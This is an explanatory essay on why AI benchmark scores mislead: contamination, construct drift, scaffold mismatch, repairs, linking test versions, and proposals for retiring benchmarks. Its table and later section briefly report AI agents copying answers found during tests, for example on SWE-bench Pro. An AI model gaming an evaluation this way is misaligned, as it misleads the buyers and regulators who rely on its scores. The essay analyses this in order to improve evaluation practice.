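Ranking models can still inform a decision if someone has studied one of them closely. If a laboratory trial has shown that model A gives novices little practical help, and model B is weaker than A on a test that ranks both correctly, it's reasonable to treat B the same way. Anthropic relies on this reasoning when it compares new models with their predecessors. The reasoning fails for a model that outscores every model anyone has studied closely, and decisions about such models are the most urgent.

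Koyejo explains why this problem is hardest for regulators. A product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot before committing. Regulators often cannot, so they depend more on evidence that is comparable and open to challenge. Companies also start to optimise for any score that a rule mentions, so a regulator may degrade a benchmark by adopting it.

Scores can show a trend only if they mean the same thing over time. Suppose the best model can solve half of a test's items without memorised answers both this year and next, but next year's models have all memorised 20% of the answers they would otherwise miss. Each year's ranking is still correct, but the top score rises from 50% to 60% entirely because of memorisation.

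A ranking would not show a slowdown either, because each year's best model can beat the previous year's whether progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down. Anyone using the trend to forecast when systems will reach some level needs to know how far apart the models are, measured on a scale that hasn't changed.

The table shows how each mechanism affects the three kinds of decision. System mismatch has two rows because the tested set-up can be weaker or stronger than the one in use.

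| Mechanism | Usual error | Choosing a model | Setting safeguards | Tracking progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination in training | Overstates ability | Favours models that remember more of the test | Causes false alarms | Exaggerates progress if newer models have seen more copies |
| Answers found during the test | Overstates ability on work with no published answer | Favours agents that copy most | Causes false alarms, unless attackers could look up the same answers | Exaggerates progress if newer agents copy more |
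| Construct drift | Usually overstates the ability now needed | Can misorder close candidates | Triggers precautions without showing a need for them; may miss a danger it does not test | Records gains that may not appear in real work |
| Mismatch: weaker set-up in the test | Understates ability | Penalises models that work badly with the test's scaffold | Misses dangerous abilities | Hides gains from better use of tools and tokens |
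| Mismatch: stronger set-up in the test | Overstates what users will get | Favours models whose best set-up the buyer will not use | Overstates what most attackers can do | Mixes better software with better models |

Buyers are mostly harmed by evaluations that overstate a model's capabilities, because these lead to disappointing purchases. Understating capabilities is usually worse when deciding on safeguards, since a developer can then release a dangerous model without protection.

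Two errors can also cancel out. A model that gains 10 points from memorized test answers and loses 10 to a poor scaffold has the right score by accident. If the testers remove only the contamination, the score will understate the model's ability by 10 points, and the model may fall below a safety threshold it had correctly crossed.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Testing with fresh items reveals contamination, comparing scores with an outcome from outside the test reveals construct drift, and rerunning the test with the current system reveals mismatch. An invented example shows how to combine these checks.

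A software company uses an agent built on a model with a published score of 70% on a bug-fixing benchmark. The company's programmers accept only 40% of the agent's patches. The company wants to know where the other 30 points went, and changes one thing at a time:

| Items | Scaffold and token budget | Judged by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark | Benchmark's own | Automatic tests | 70% |
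| 200 of the company's recent bugs | Benchmark's own | Automatic tests | 60% |
| The same 200 bugs | Company's own | Automatic tests | 52% |
| The same 200 bugs | Company's own | Company's programmers | 40% |

The drop from 70% to 60% estimates contamination, provided the new bugs are about as hard as the old ones. Mismatch accounts for the 8 points lost with the company's own scaffold. The last 12 points are the gap between passing the tests and satisfying a programmer. The company would have to repeat the comparison later with newer models to find out whether that gap is drift, and so growing.

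Without these checks, the company might attribute all 30 points to leaked answers and pay for a private test. The new test would lower the score by 10 points and leave the other 20 unexplained.

Fresh items may happen to be harder than the old ones, so testers should also give both sets to human solvers, as LiveBrowseComp did, or to a model that cannot have memorised either. With only 200 bugs, the 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the company could not have detected a 3-point effect. To separate training leaks from copying during the test, testers can rerun the old items with web access and stored history blocked.

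None of these checks will detect practice on similar tasks. Giving every model the same practice before the test removes the advantage it gives, but this requires training the models, which isn't possible for many closed ones.

### What each repair fixes

| Repair | What it fixes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private items | Leaks into training data and web copies, while the items stay secret | Drift, mismatch | Outsiders can't look for flawed items |
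| Continual refresh | Leaks older than the new items | Drift, mismatch | New items every cycle, and a broken trend |
| Disguised items | Memory tied to familiar names and code | Drift, mismatch | Checking that each task still works |
| Equal practice for every model | Unequal preparation | Drift, mismatch, leaked answers | Training every model before testing it |
| Reruns with new scaffolds and budgets | Mismatch | Leaks, drift | Repeated runs, including older models |
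| Revalidation against real outcomes | Measures drift, so that testers can correct for it | Leaks, mismatch | Time, human judges, small samples |
| Retirement | Continued use of a bad test | The need for a replacement | A gap in the record |

Private items become less secret with use, because testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's servers. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which organisers would seal the tasks and developers would have to submit a frozen system before anyone saw them. The organisers would then run every system with the same scaffold and publish the tasks, scoring code and results. This prevents developers from tuning a system to the tasks and still lets outsiders find flawed items, but each set of tasks can be used only once.

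Keeping test questions secret doesn't fix construct drift. Secrecy helps the score remain good evidence of the tested ability, but it doesn't keep that ability relevant to the decision. The office-work exam was private and still became a poor guide. Secrecy may also make drift harder to notice, because outsiders can't compare the questions with current work.

Disguising old items, as SchrodingerRepo does with code, takes less work than writing new ones, but it removes the advantage a model legitimately gains from knowing a project.

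Equal practice is most useful for a buyer who intends to train the chosen model further, or for a safety decision about a model that attackers could train. It can also reveal ability that an unfamiliar format conceals. Wang and Heckel tested base models on a clinical benchmark that requires diagnosing a patient from the history, examination, laboratory results and scans. The models scored low at first, but after the short course of training their scores were comparable to human doctors' scores. A hospital that will use a model without such training should rely on the score from before training.

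Reruns are the only repair for mismatch, and adding more items is a poor substitute. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark is

$$R=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i\,n_a}}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ is the variance from models suiting particular tasks, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. There are $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the error terms containing $\sigma_{IM}^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ toward zero, but leaves $\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a$ unchanged. On the benchmarks studied, an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097.

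Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. This helps someone who wants a general ranking of agents more than it helps a buyer with one specific job. Hardt's warning about combined rankings also applies.

Revalidation means checking now and then that scores still predict something people care about. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggests using the judging that people already do for one another. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. A system could likewise submit a paper to a law review or enter a short-story contest. Such results are hard to dismiss as artefacts of a benchmark, but they arrive slowly and in small numbers. Outcomes less directly tied to the model, such as a company's software releases, also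 depend on people, so a weak result there may be poor evidence about the model.

### Linking versions of a test

Refreshing the items interrupts a trend, because nobody knows how much of a change in scores comes from the new items. Suppose last year's best model scored 50% on version 1 of a test, and this year's best scores 55% on version 2. If version 2 is harder, the five-point gain understates the progress.

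Running last year's model on version 2 settles the matter. If it scores 40%, the new model is 15 points ahead on the same items. To express this on the old scale, one can assume that the chance $p$ of solving an item depends on a model's ability $g$ and the version's difficulty $b$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=g-b$$

The old model's fall from 50% to 40% means version 2 is harder by about 0.41 on this scale. Adding that to the new model's result gives an estimated 65% on version 1, so the real gain was about 15 points, not 5.

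The conversion assumes that the old model scored lower on version 2 only because version 2 is harder. If the model had memorised some of version 1, part of the drop came from memorised answers no longer helping, and the 65% is too high. Comparing the two models directly on version 2 avoids this problem. A careful link between the versions would use several old models, and it has to be made while they are still available.

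Ratings based on head-to-head votes have the same weakness. A simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* assumes two kinds of task. Model A beats model B in 90% of contests on the first kind and loses 80% on the second. If model B leaves the site before users move to the second kind, its rating will reflect only the tasks it usually lost.

### A procedure for retirement

Some tests aren't worth repairing. San Joaquin and colleagues propose retiring them in three phases: assessing the benchmark, publishing a report, and notifying its users. Their seven grounds for retirement are saturation, contamination, unbalanced test data, a high rate of labelling errors, a task that no longer matters, assumptions that no longer hold, and changes in the meaning of words or labels. None specifically covers a mismatch between the tested system and the one in use, though the list is deliberately open-ended.

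A benchmark can be retired in part. Removing leaked items or correcting labels may be enough to deal with contamination or errors. About 6.5% of all MMLU questions have errors, but reviewers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed, so one could drop virology and keep the other subjects. If the task is obsolete or an assumption has failed, the whole benchmark usually has to be retired, because correcting individual items would not help. This applies to most cases of construct drift.

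The report should name the affected version, explain the decision, set a timetable, suggest an alternative and advise readers how to interpret old results. Anyone who disagrees can appeal to independent reviewers. Researchers could still use a retired benchmark for historical work.

The EU's AI Office administers the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that it use this role to keep lists of retired benchmarks for safety-critical abilities, such as those related to biological weapons. The office would review the benchmarks periodically, using published criticism, expert advice or its own tests. It would then notify national authorities, and companies selling models in the EU would have to update their documentation by a deadline. The proposal would matter most where benchmark results help determine a model's legal obligations.

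The proposal also calls for lists that depend on context, so an authority could treat rankings and levels differently. For example, it could retire a test for threshold decisions but still allow it for comparing models that developers have prepared equally.

A list would need frequent revision. The paper includes an invented retirement notice for the original SWE-bench, effective in November 2025, with SWE-bench Verified as the recommended replacement. OpenAI abandoned Verified three months after that date, and later abandoned Verified's own replacement too.

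### Who would retire a flattering test?

Developers know their benchmarks best but often have little reason to maintain them. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, which in this study were tests of harmful behaviour such as bias or bad mental-health advice. All five recognised that such tests lose validity, but only one regularly updated his benchmark, and he gave each new dataset an estimated expiry date. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and did not plan to.

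Benchmark developers blamed a lack of incentives, time and money for not updating their benchmarks. One had intended to improve his but never found out whether anyone was using it. Another could not easily get the new data an update would require. The developers who worked in industry based their own safety decisions on internal evaluations rather than published benchmarks. These evaluations changed constantly and drew on expert attacks, user logs and feedback.

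Makers of capability benchmarks probably have the same trouble getting feedback and funding for maintenance, although five people recruited mainly through professional networks and social media can't represent the field, and tests of harmful behaviour differ from tests of ability. The internal evaluations should suffer less from drift and mismatch, since the companies test current products against current use. But outsiders can rarely check these evaluations, so Li and colleagues ask companies to publish at least a general description of their methods. They also suggest that a body such as the US standards institute NIST collect information on how people use benchmarks and pass it to the makers.

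Model developers have a more direct conflict of interest. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that AI companies gain little by retiring the benchmarks where their models look best, and that changing tests complicates their earlier claims. Benchmark makers may also want to protect their reputation and past work.

Whether a developer benefits from a high or low score depends on the decision the score informs. A developer selling a coding agent benefits from a high score, so it has little reason to look for leaked answers. On a test of dangerous abilities, the same developer benefits from a low score if a high one would require expensive safeguards, which gives it little reason to look for a better scaffold that might raise the score. An outside reviewer who checks only for inflated scores would miss scores that understate what the model can do.

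OpenAI retired two benchmarks that it had promoted. When it retired SWE-bench Verified, competitors held at least two of the three highest scores, so it probably lost little by doing so. Cursor and Datacurve both had their own benchmarks to promote when they exposed copying on SWE-bench Pro. These cases suggest that criticism of a test is most likely to come from those who are losing on it or promoting an alternative, though that does not make OpenAI's audit wrong.

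Buyers and the public have the strongest reason to want a misleading benchmark retired, but they usually lack the access to prove that it misleads. San Joaquin and colleagues therefore want third parties to be able to retire a benchmark even against its maker's wishes, and want makers to write a retirement plan when they create one. Under such a plan, a benchmark could stop counting towards safeguard decisions once scores on fresh items fall 5 points below scores on the old ones. The maker would have to agree to that rule before knowing whose scores it would affect.
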